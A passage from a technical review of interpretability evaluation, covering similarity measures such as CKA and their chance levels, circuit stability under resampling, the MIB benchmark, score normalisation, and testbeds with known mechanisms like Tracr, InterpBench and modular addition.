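| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

The "outputs" columns give rank correlations between each measure and differences in output. The "labels" columns show how well each measure separated networks trained on different labels, where 1 is a perfect score. No measure was best throughout. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap ranked first for images.

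These tests use behaviour or training history as a substitute for the truth about representations. The rescaled XOR network has the same outputs as the original, so a test based on outputs would count CKA's score of 0.82 as an error. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A measure can also rank high on such tests without capturing what the network uses. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* compares two effects of ablating parts of a network: the loss of information that a linear probe can decode, and the loss of the network's own performance. Every measure tested was more sensitive to the loss of decodable information than to the loss of performance. Similarity scores can therefore reflect information that the network does not use, which is also the main weakness of probes.

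### Similarity by chance

Two layers of unrelated random numbers do not have a CKA of 0. If each has d units and the researcher uses n inputs, the expected value is roughly

chance level of CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, this gives a chance level of 0.09 for 100 units, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.89 for 8,000. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. It is k / (n − 1), or 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

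A standard correction, debiased CKA, removes the terms that compare an input with itself. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity between random tables with 1,024 rows and up to 250,000 columns. Researchers can check it on their own data by shuffling one network's inputs so that its rows no longer match the other network's. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which compares networks on 25,000 inputs, debiased CKA was at most 0.0005 after this shuffling.

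Using only some of the units causes an error in the other direction. This matters most in neuroscience, where a recording covers a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that CKA corrected only for the sampling of inputs is then too low by a factor of about

1 / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)]

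where γ is the effective number of dimensions in each full representation and Q is the number of units sampled. With 101 dimensions and 100 sampled units on each side, the factor is 0.5, so two identical representations would score about 0.5.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no estimator of CKA or squared Procrustes distance can be free of bias when researchers sample both inputs and units. They recommend a related distance for small samples:

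CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2·S(X, Y)

Here S is CKA's numerator, adjusted for the numbers of inputs and units. This distance does have an unbiased estimator. Its error shrinks as either sample grows, and complex inputs such as natural images do not slow the rate. However, CKD has no fixed scale, so multiplying all of one layer's activations by 10 changes CKD but not CKA. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is better in general.

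### Whether large models converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations approach a shared model of the world, even when one model processes images and another text. Much of the evidence consists of similarity scores that rise with model size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that these scores would rise even without convergence. Larger models are wider, which raises the similarity expected by chance. Researchers also usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and larger models have more layers and so more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

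Their correction works for any measure:

1. Compute the score s in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and repeat the whole calculation.
3. Do this many times, for example 200, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

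A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. They measured how closely each score followed the language models' ranking by capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
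| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the distances between neighbours do not seem to match across models.

The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are much weaker than before but not zero, and losing the trend does not show that large models are dissimilar. Xiong and colleagues add that setting an empirical zero point does not remove the bias from sampling inputs and units. However, the shuffling procedure closely matched debiased CKA in Gröger and colleagues' tests, and it detected real signals in simulated data.

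*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) seems at first to contradict the result. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models on ordinary web text and found more agreement on the overall arrangement than on close neighbours. RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, about 0.31 over pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest 20% to the other, and about 0.10 over pairs within the nearest 0.5%.

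Gröger and colleagues ask whether agreement grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla ask how much agreement there is at each scale. Wu and Khosla's score also depends on how distances are ranked, not just on which points are neighbours, and Gröger and colleagues also found weak agreement on short distances. Part of the drop to 0.10 may be statistical, since correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range of values. But Wu and Khosla showed with artificial data that their score can also be higher for neighbours than overall.

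### Similar representations, different functions

We can infer little about function from similarity alone, even when it is measured perfectly. If the outgoing weight of h2 is changed from −2 to 0, the XOR network computes OR, but its hidden layer stays the same, so every measure gives a perfect score. Conversely, the two hand-written XOR networks compute the same function, but the linear CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.04.

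Trained networks show the gap too. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language of nested brackets, in which the model must close each of 20 bracket types with the matching type. They varied the width from 16 to 256 and trained three networks from different seeds at each width. They compared the networks at the second attention layer, which uses nesting depth to find the bracket that needs closing.

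As width increased, CKA between networks of the same width rose, but their predictions of the next bracket matched less often on sentences nested more deeply than any in training. All the networks were almost perfect on new sentences with familiar nesting depths, so a test on familiar data would have missed this difference. One explanation is that the researchers compared the wrong part of the networks. They had reason to compare the attention layer because of the algorithm the networks appeared to use, but similarity between the outputs of the second layer's MLP tracked the match in predictions more closely. Other similarity measures also gave different results for the same networks.

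Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how far representation can vary independently of function in a two-layer linear network. The network's output is W₂W₁x, and its hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation but not the output. They derived formulas for every set of weights that achieves the lowest possible training error, and could choose weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task.

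The freedom largely disappears if the network must also keep either its weights, or both its hidden activations and its outgoing weights, as small as possible. Each requirement leaves only one possible pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. But the two patterns generally differ, so networks that compute the same function can match imperfectly under RSA.

Resistance to noise in the weights pushes a network towards such a solution, but Braun and colleagues proved that performing well on new data and resisting noise in the inputs do not. The rescaled XOR network shows why noise in the weights matters. For the input (1, 1), adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight of h2 changes the original network's output from 0 to 0.1, which still gives the answer 0. In the rescaled network, where h2 is 10, the same addition changes the output to 1 and makes the answer wrong.

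They found similar behaviour in a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding idle ones changed the representation without affecting the output, but made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. Representations are therefore more informative about function when training favours small weights, which common training methods tend to do but do not guarantee.

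*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar representations. The proof covers a family of models that includes language models trained to predict the next token.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, state that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. They call two representations functionally similar if they hold the same information about a task, so that an ideal reader could do equally well with either. The OR example is consistent with this claim because the identical hidden layers of the XOR and OR networks meet that definition, even though the networks compute different functions and the OR network does not use all the information it has.

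Stitching tests this kind of similarity directly. Researchers train a small map from one network's layer to the other's, run the rest of the second network on the result, and divide the accuracy they get by the second network's normal accuracy. Almudévar and Ortega show that success in one direction is not enough to show similarity, because a map can always produce a representation with less information from one with more. They recommend stitching both ways and reporting the lower score. The score also depends on how flexible the map is, as scores do with alignment maps in causal abstraction.

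### Whether two networks share an interpretation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use representational similarity to assess whether two networks follow the same algorithm, without first identifying the algorithm. If a small model matched a large one, researchers could study the small one instead.

They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations: any network that fits one description also fits the other. Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They start from a network with a known circuit and alter components outside it, which should leave the algorithm intact. The resulting score, congruity, comes from repeating these steps n times:

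1. Make an altered variant of each network.
2. For each network, check whether its representation is at least as close to its own variant's as to the other network's. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn each representation into the other.
3. Add 1 to a running total s for each network that is.

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks are as alike as variants of a single network, each check should succeed about half the time, and s/n and congruity are then both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

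Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

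They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, where earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their representations less alike even if they used the same algorithm. A stronger test would compare models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one.

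In the last experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. They had expected it to be higher for tokens that depend mainly on grammar. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and for punctuation at the end of sentences, but no higher for articles and prepositions.

Measuring congruity does not require describing an algorithm, but it still requires a circuit for each language model, because researchers must know which components they can safely alter. If the circuit leaves out a backup component, altering that component may change the algorithm. Congruity can also rise for the wrong reason if the variants differ so much that a network is no closer to its own variant than to a network with a different algorithm. Sun and Toneva's theory allows for this case, so a high score is more convincing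 when the variants stay close together.

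## Whether a score carries over to other prompts, tasks and models

Most interpretability scores come from one set of prompts, one task and one model, but researchers usually want to draw wider conclusions from them. An explanation carries over to new prompts if the network uses the same mechanism on them. A metric carries over to a new task if the network can do the task and equal scores mean roughly the same thing on both tasks. A ranking of methods carries over to a new model if the same methods work best on both models.

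### Finding the same circuit from different prompts

Automated methods for finding circuits typically score every connection on each prompt, average the scores and keep those connections with the highest averages. A different sample of prompts gives different averages and possibly a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) therefore treats a circuit as a statistical estimate and measures how much it varies.

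Their main tool is the bootstrap, which estimates this variation without new data. It draws a dataset of the original size at random from the existing prompts, with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The researchers then repeat the whole search on the resampled data. Suppose a circuit keeps the two best of three connections:

| Connection | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
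|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

The original circuit is A and B. If a resample contains prompts 1, 2, 2 and 4, B averages 2.5 and C averages 3.25, so the circuit becomes A and C. C replaces B in 5 out of 16 resamples, or 31%.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits with connections E₁ and E₂:

J = (number of connections in both E₁ and E₂) / (number in at least one of them)

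The circuits {A, B} and {A, C} share one of their three connections, so J is 0.33. Over random pairs of resamples, J averages 0.71. With 100 prompts, half like prompt 1 and half like prompt 2, C would replace B in only about 2% of resamples, so more data can remove most of this kind of instability.

Méloux and colleagues ran the EAP-IG method on 100 bootstrap samples for each combination of task and model. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index.

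| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
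| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 when they share 89% of their connections. Only GPT-2's agreement circuit meets this criterion.

These overlaps are still far above chance, since two random circuits that each contain 1% of a network's connections would have an index of about 0.005. The index also depends on circuit size. Replacing one connection lowers it to 0.5 in a circuit of three connections but only to 0.92 in a circuit of 25. Some of the Llama circuits for the indirect-object task had between 3 and 12 connections, so a few borderline choices about which connections to include could account for much of their instability.

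The bootstrap gave less overlap than new datasets, which is surprising because a bootstrap sample imitates a fresh sample of the same size, so the two should vary by similar amounts. On the indirect-object task, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits also disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and on 15% with new datasets. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But such a large difference in error suggests that the datasets also differed in some other way, such as size.

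A stable circuit can be unfaithful. On new datasets, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for subject–verb agreement had an average overlap of 0.80 but disagreed with the model on 77% of prompts.

Some of the variation comes from the network itself. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed each connection's exact effect on each prompt by replacing its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect. EAP, a faster approximation, often gave a standard deviation larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces the uncertainty in both cases. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has an uncertainty of about 10%. This uncertainty matters most for connections near the cut-off, like B and C.

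The circuits found also depend on how the prompts are corrupted, just as faithfulness scores depend on the choice of ablation. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, the circuits changed with the noise level. They also varied several settings at once and found 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2. Of the 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only a handful appeared in more than 80% of circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that giving important connections more weight might reveal a stable core.

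Researchers can also keep the components fixed and test whether their effect persists when the wording changes. Barez and colleagues give a score for this. If s is the drop in performance from ablating the components on one paraphrase of a prompt, then across its paraphrases

consistency = 1 − variance of s / average of s²

Effects of 2 and 4 on two paraphrases give a score of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Effects of 2 and −2 give 0, because the components help on one paraphrase and do equal harm on the other.

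### A guarantee against changes to the examples

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap a search method in a procedure that comes with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on what remains, and repeat the process 1,000 times with different deletions.
3. Certify a component as "in" if the evidence shows that its chance of selection is above a threshold τ, and as "out" if its chance of exclusion is above τ.
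4. Abstain on every other component and leave it out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. Replacing one image can affect only the 40% of runs that keep it, so a component selected in more than 95% of runs would still appear in more than 55%. Replacing two could affect 64% of runs, so a majority would no longer be guaranteed.

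Anani and colleagues prove that each certified component keeps its majority after any r edits, which is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit stays the same. A component selected in 96% of runs could fall to 56% after one replacement, miss the 95% threshold and drop out of a newly computed circuit. A component on which the method had abstained could also enter. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, but it covers which components the search selects, not whether the circuit is faithful.

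The guarantees for language-task circuits cover 8 to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. The figure of 59 comes from deleting each prompt with 99% probability, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. Even after 59 edits, about 55% of runs would contain none of the edited prompts. This guarantee describes what the search finds when run on about one prompt at a time.

### When the new inputs differ in kind

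Resampling and small edits keep most of the original data. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which gives statistical guarantees for average scores, defines each average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. More samples make the estimate of that average more precise, but they provide no evidence about inputs outside that distribution.

Friedman and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simplified version of a model can match the original on familiar data and fail on other data. In the XOR network, for example, h2 is always 0 on data without the input (1, 1), so h1 accounts for all of the hidden layer's variance. Dropping the directions that do not vary removes h2 without changing any output on those inputs, but the simplified network gives the wrong answer on (1, 1).

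Anani and colleagues looked for circuits in ResNet-101, an image classifier, using 50 photographs of each class from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They then tested the circuits on the same photographs and on harder, unfamiliar sets, including OOD-CV, which shows objects in unusual settings and poses, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. The table shows accuracy at the best circuit size.

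| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

Certified circuits classify better by this measure, and Anani and colleagues conclude that they generalise better. But these figures also show that the circuits are not faithful to the network on the new images. If a circuit classifies 94% of images correctly and the network 7%, their outputs must differ on at least 87%. The test is also easy to pass by accident. It applies each circuit only to images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%.

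Repeating the search on the new images gives more relevant evidence. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with those found on ImageNet than ordinary circuits did, although both varied widely on a set of images from outside ImageNet's classes. A direct test of whether an explanation carries over would compare a fixed circuit's answers on the new data with the network's answers, including the network's mistakes.

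### A shared benchmark for circuits and variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that applies the same tests to many methods, tasks and models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm. The tasks include indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt has fixed counterfactual versions for interventions, so everyone tests the same contrast. For indirect objects, the private test set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

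Researchers can study how a model does a task only if the model can do it. GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object 92% of the time but answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so Mueller and colleagues did not look for a multiple-choice circuit in it.

The distance score is the area between 1 and a curve of normalised faithfulness, so 0 is best. The curve uses straight lines to join measurements at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, to avoid favouring one size. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness until they included every connection would score about 0.75. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

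This score is a weak guide to which method finds the smallest adequate circuit, because small circuits contribute little to it. Circuits with up to 10% of the connections cover only a tenth of the curve's width, while those with more than 50% cover half of it. If one method became perfectly faithful with 10% of the connections and another with 1%, their scores would differ by only about 0.07.

EAP-IG did best overall. Methods that selected whole components did worse than those that selected connections, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections.

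For variables, the benchmark mostly uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer, Gemma-2 | Position of answer, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Country, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95% (97%) | 77% (93%) | 54% (65%) | 58% (64%) |
| Selected units | 84% (99%) | 63% (84%) | 47% (58%) | 53% (59%) |
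| Selected SAE latents | 73% (90%) | 51% (65%) | 38% (55%) | 50% (57%) |
| Whole activation | 61% (100%) | 44% (77%) | 35% (45%) | 47% (53%) |

The first two variables come from multiple-choice questions, the third from addition and the fourth from the RAVEL facts about cities. DAS generally did best, as expected, since it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. SAE latents were no better than the network's own units. Mueller and colleagues found only weak evidence for a carry variable in Llama-3.1. Sutter and colleagues later appeared to find this variable with their more flexible map.

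In the last row, swapping the whole activation at the best layer changed the answer as intended every time, even though this doesn't isolate any specific variable. A method's score of 97% or 99% at that layer is therefore no evidence that it found one.

MIB is still in use, and Barez and colleagues list it among the field's benchmarks in their 2026 survey. MIB's datasets are fixed, but *CircuitKIT* turns users' own question-and-answer data into circuit-finding tasks. Benchmarks such as MIB test only whether a method can locate a circuit's components, so *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds a benchmark for explaining what those components do.

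### Putting two tasks on the same scale

Raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare. An accuracy of 70% is more impressive on a four-choice question, where guessing gives 25%, than on a yes-or-no question, where it gives 50%. The ceiling may also differ, since a circuit that matched a model perfectly would have only the model's own accuracy. Some scores do not even share a unit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) measures performance by a difference in logits for indirect objects and by a difference in probabilities for Greater-Than. It puts both on one scale with the normalisation already described for circuit faithfulness, which in general terms is

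normalised score = (score − control) / (ceiling − control)

The control is the score when every signal comes from the corrupted prompt, and the ceiling is the intact model's score. With invented numbers:

| | Indirect object (logits) | Greater-Than (probabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Circuit | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Normalised score | 2.5 / 3.0 = 0.83 | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 |

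Normalising scores can reverse a comparison. In the MIB results for Llama-3.1, DAS averages 58% for the country variable and 54% for the carry variable. Swapping the whole activation, used here as the control, averages 47% and 35%. If scores are rescaled so that the control is 0 and a score of 100% is 1, DAS gets 11/53 (0.21) for country and 19/65 (0.29) for carry. The choice of control therefore needs as much justification as the choice of metric.

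The normalisation formula aligns only the two ends of the scale, with the control at 0 and the full model at 1. Suppose the logit difference between two answers is 4 for the full model, 2 for a circuit and 0 for the control. The circuit recovers 50% of the logit difference. But the difference in probability is 0.96 for the model and 0.76 for the circuit, so the same circuit recovers 79% of the probability difference. Two circuits that both have a normalised score of 0.8, one for indirect objects and one for Greater-Than, may therefore not be equally good.

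The result also becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the control, because the formula divides any error in the circuit's score by the gap between them. If the control is 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.90, an error of 0.01 changes the normalised score by 0.025. If the ceiling is 0.52, the same error changes it by 0.5. A circuit with a true score of 0.51 could then appear to recover anywhere from none to all of the model's performance. Errors in the control and the ceiling add to the uncertainty.

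Barez and colleagues mention a 2026 alternative by Wu and Barez that always stays between 0 and 1. Bounded scores stop a few extreme prompts from dominating an average, but clipping values above 1 would hide circuits that overshoot. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models that process images and text read bar charts, does not clip its ratios and reports that no sample had a gap smaller than one millionth. That check rules out division by zero, but a gap of 0.001 would pass and still multiply errors by 1,000. A more useful safeguard is to exclude tasks or prompts whose gap is small compared with the measurement error, using a limit set before seeing the results.

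### Whether the best method stays the best

MIB also shows how the rankings of methods change between models. The table gives each method's distance score on the indirect-object task, with lower scores being better. Exact patching measures the effect of replacing each connection separately, while EAP and EAP-IG approximate that effect. The information flow routes method selects connections by how similar the signals at their two ends are, without intervening on the network.

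| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 but did much worse than its own approximations on Qwen. Information flow routes clearly beat random selection on GPT-2 but lost to it on Gemma and Llama. The two versions of EAP-IG did well on all four models.

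That ranking does not fully carry over to other tasks either. On the harder science questions, Llama's scores were 0.18 for plain EAP, 0.22 for EAP-IG with inputs and 0.37 for EAP-IG with activations.

Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons why exact patching did poorly on Qwen. Exact patching is slow, so they used fewer examples for it. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. EAP also scores connections one at a time, so running it on the same reduced set of examples would help separate these explanations.

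## Testing metrics on networks whose mechanism is known

When exact patching and its approximations pick different circuits in Qwen, researchers have no known correct circuit to compare them with. If they know a network's mechanism, they can check whether a method finds it. They can get such a network by compiling a program into weights, training a network to follow a chosen circuit, or working out by hand what a small trained network does.

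### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to MLPs and attention heads. The compiler lists the values each variable can take, builds an MLP or head for each step of the program, arranges these in layers and writes out the weights. Every variable gets its own directions in activation space.

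One of the programs computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For "xacx" the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network needs one MLP, which marks each token as "x" or not, and one attention head, which averages the marks over the current and earlier tokens.

Most weights in a compiled network are zero and no two features overlap, which is rarely true of trained networks. To make the networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. The "x" network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones stayed at about 0.8. It seemed to store each number's target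 position as a single quantity, whereas the program used a separate signal for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly.

Lindner and colleagues regard passing a test on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method, not a full validation. But a method can appear to fail such a test because the answer key is wrong for that method.

### One program, two correct circuits

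In 2023 Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding methods on the "x" network, which they called X-Proportion: ACDC, subnetwork probing (which learns which components to keep) and head importance scoring (which estimates each component's importance from gradients). None of the methods fully recovered the circuit that Conmy and colleagues took to be correct. Miller and colleagues traced this failure to one connection.

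| Connection | What the network uses it for | In the circuit under zero ablation | In the circuit under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP | Identity of each token | Yes | Yes |
| MLP to attention head | Whether each token is "x" | Yes | Yes |
| Input to attention head | Position of each token | Yes | No |
| Attention head to output | Share of tokens that are "x" | Yes | Yes |

The head needs the positions to average over the right tokens. The third token is in position 3 in every prompt, so resampling this connection replaces the position information with an identical copy and the output stays the same. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the head can no longer distinguish earlier tokens from later ones.

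Conmy and colleagues' answer key included the connection, as zero ablation requires, but all three methods used resampling or an approximation to it. A method that perfectly recovered the resampling circuit would find three of the four connections and appear to miss a quarter of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the answer key, all three methods recovered it perfectly. The same happened with a compiled network that reverses its input.

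Miller and colleagues had also changed subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to assess connections instead of whole components, so the new key may not account for all of the improvement over the 2023 results. But the table shows that knowing all the weights is not enough to determine a single correct circuit. Researchers also have to decide whether tracking positions is part of the task.

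### Training a network to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers designed to have known circuits but more realistic weights. Of these, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

They started from an existing method, interchange intervention training. It assigns each part of the chosen circuit to a component of a new network, then trains the network so that interchange interventions on those components change its output in the same way as the corresponding interventions on the circuit.

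This leaves the other components free to affect the output. Suppose the circuit computes 3x + 2, and the network has three units:

u = 3x + 2, v = x, w = −x
output = u + v + w

If only u has an assigned role, every swap of u gives the predicted output because v and w cancel, but changing v or w alone changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that applies whenever swapping an unassigned component changes the output. They trained their 16 main networks until every assigned swap in the validation data had the predicted effect and no unassigned swap changed the answer.

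A component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant, because resampling a constant doesn't change it. In the InterpBench version of the "x" network, resampling a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, but zeroing one changed 43%. In another network, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues used resampling to define which components are outside the circuit, so these results weaken the earlier evidence that zero ablation misranks circuits on InterpBench.

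The penalty also tests only one unassigned component at a time. When Gupta and colleagues ablated all of them together in the "x" network, only 28.9% of outputs stayed within 0.1 of their original values, a wide margin for outputs between 0 and 1. They suggest that ablating many components at once pushes activations outside their normal range. Effects too small to notice individually could also add up.

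Gupta and colleagues report that the networks' weights are distributed similarly to those of ordinary trained networks, which they present as evidence of realism. The networks also respond to ACDC's pruning more like ordinary networks than compiled ones do. Neither result shows that ordinary training would produce the same circuits.

The training method left at least one peculiarity that affects the rankings. Gradients in these networks are very small, possibly because training continued until both swap tests were perfect. Plain EAP, which relies on gradients, did poorly, while ACDC and EAP-IG did best and were statistically indistinguishable. But on several language models in the MIB benchmark, plain EAP came close to the best methods. Small gradients may explain part of this difference, though the two benchmarks also score circuits differently.

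Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in these networks will not give faithful results on large ones. This does not follow if the method fails because of how they trained the networks. Success on InterpBench is also limited evidence that a method will work on a language model, because each network performs one small task and a language model performs many at once. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because the networks have too few features.

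### Working out a trained network by hand

Researchers can train a small network in the ordinary way and then reverse-engineer it, rather than imposing a mechanism on it. The best-known example is a network trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. For example, 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock, where p = 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer trained with p = 113. They concluded that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

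1. Turn a and b into points at angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Combine the points to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
3. Give each possible answer c a logit of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With k = 1, an answer off by 1 gets a logit of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network therefore adds waves of five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five were equally strong, the correct answer would get a logit of 5 and the answers on either side of it would get about −2.

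Ablations supported this account. Keeping only the five key frequencies in the logits lowered the network's loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry those frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability.

Nanda and colleagues used the mechanism to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to answer new examples correctly only much later. They defined two measures:

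- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the mechanism becomes able to solve the task by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Training epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new examples | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
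| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | The network memorises the training data |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high | The circular mechanism forms |
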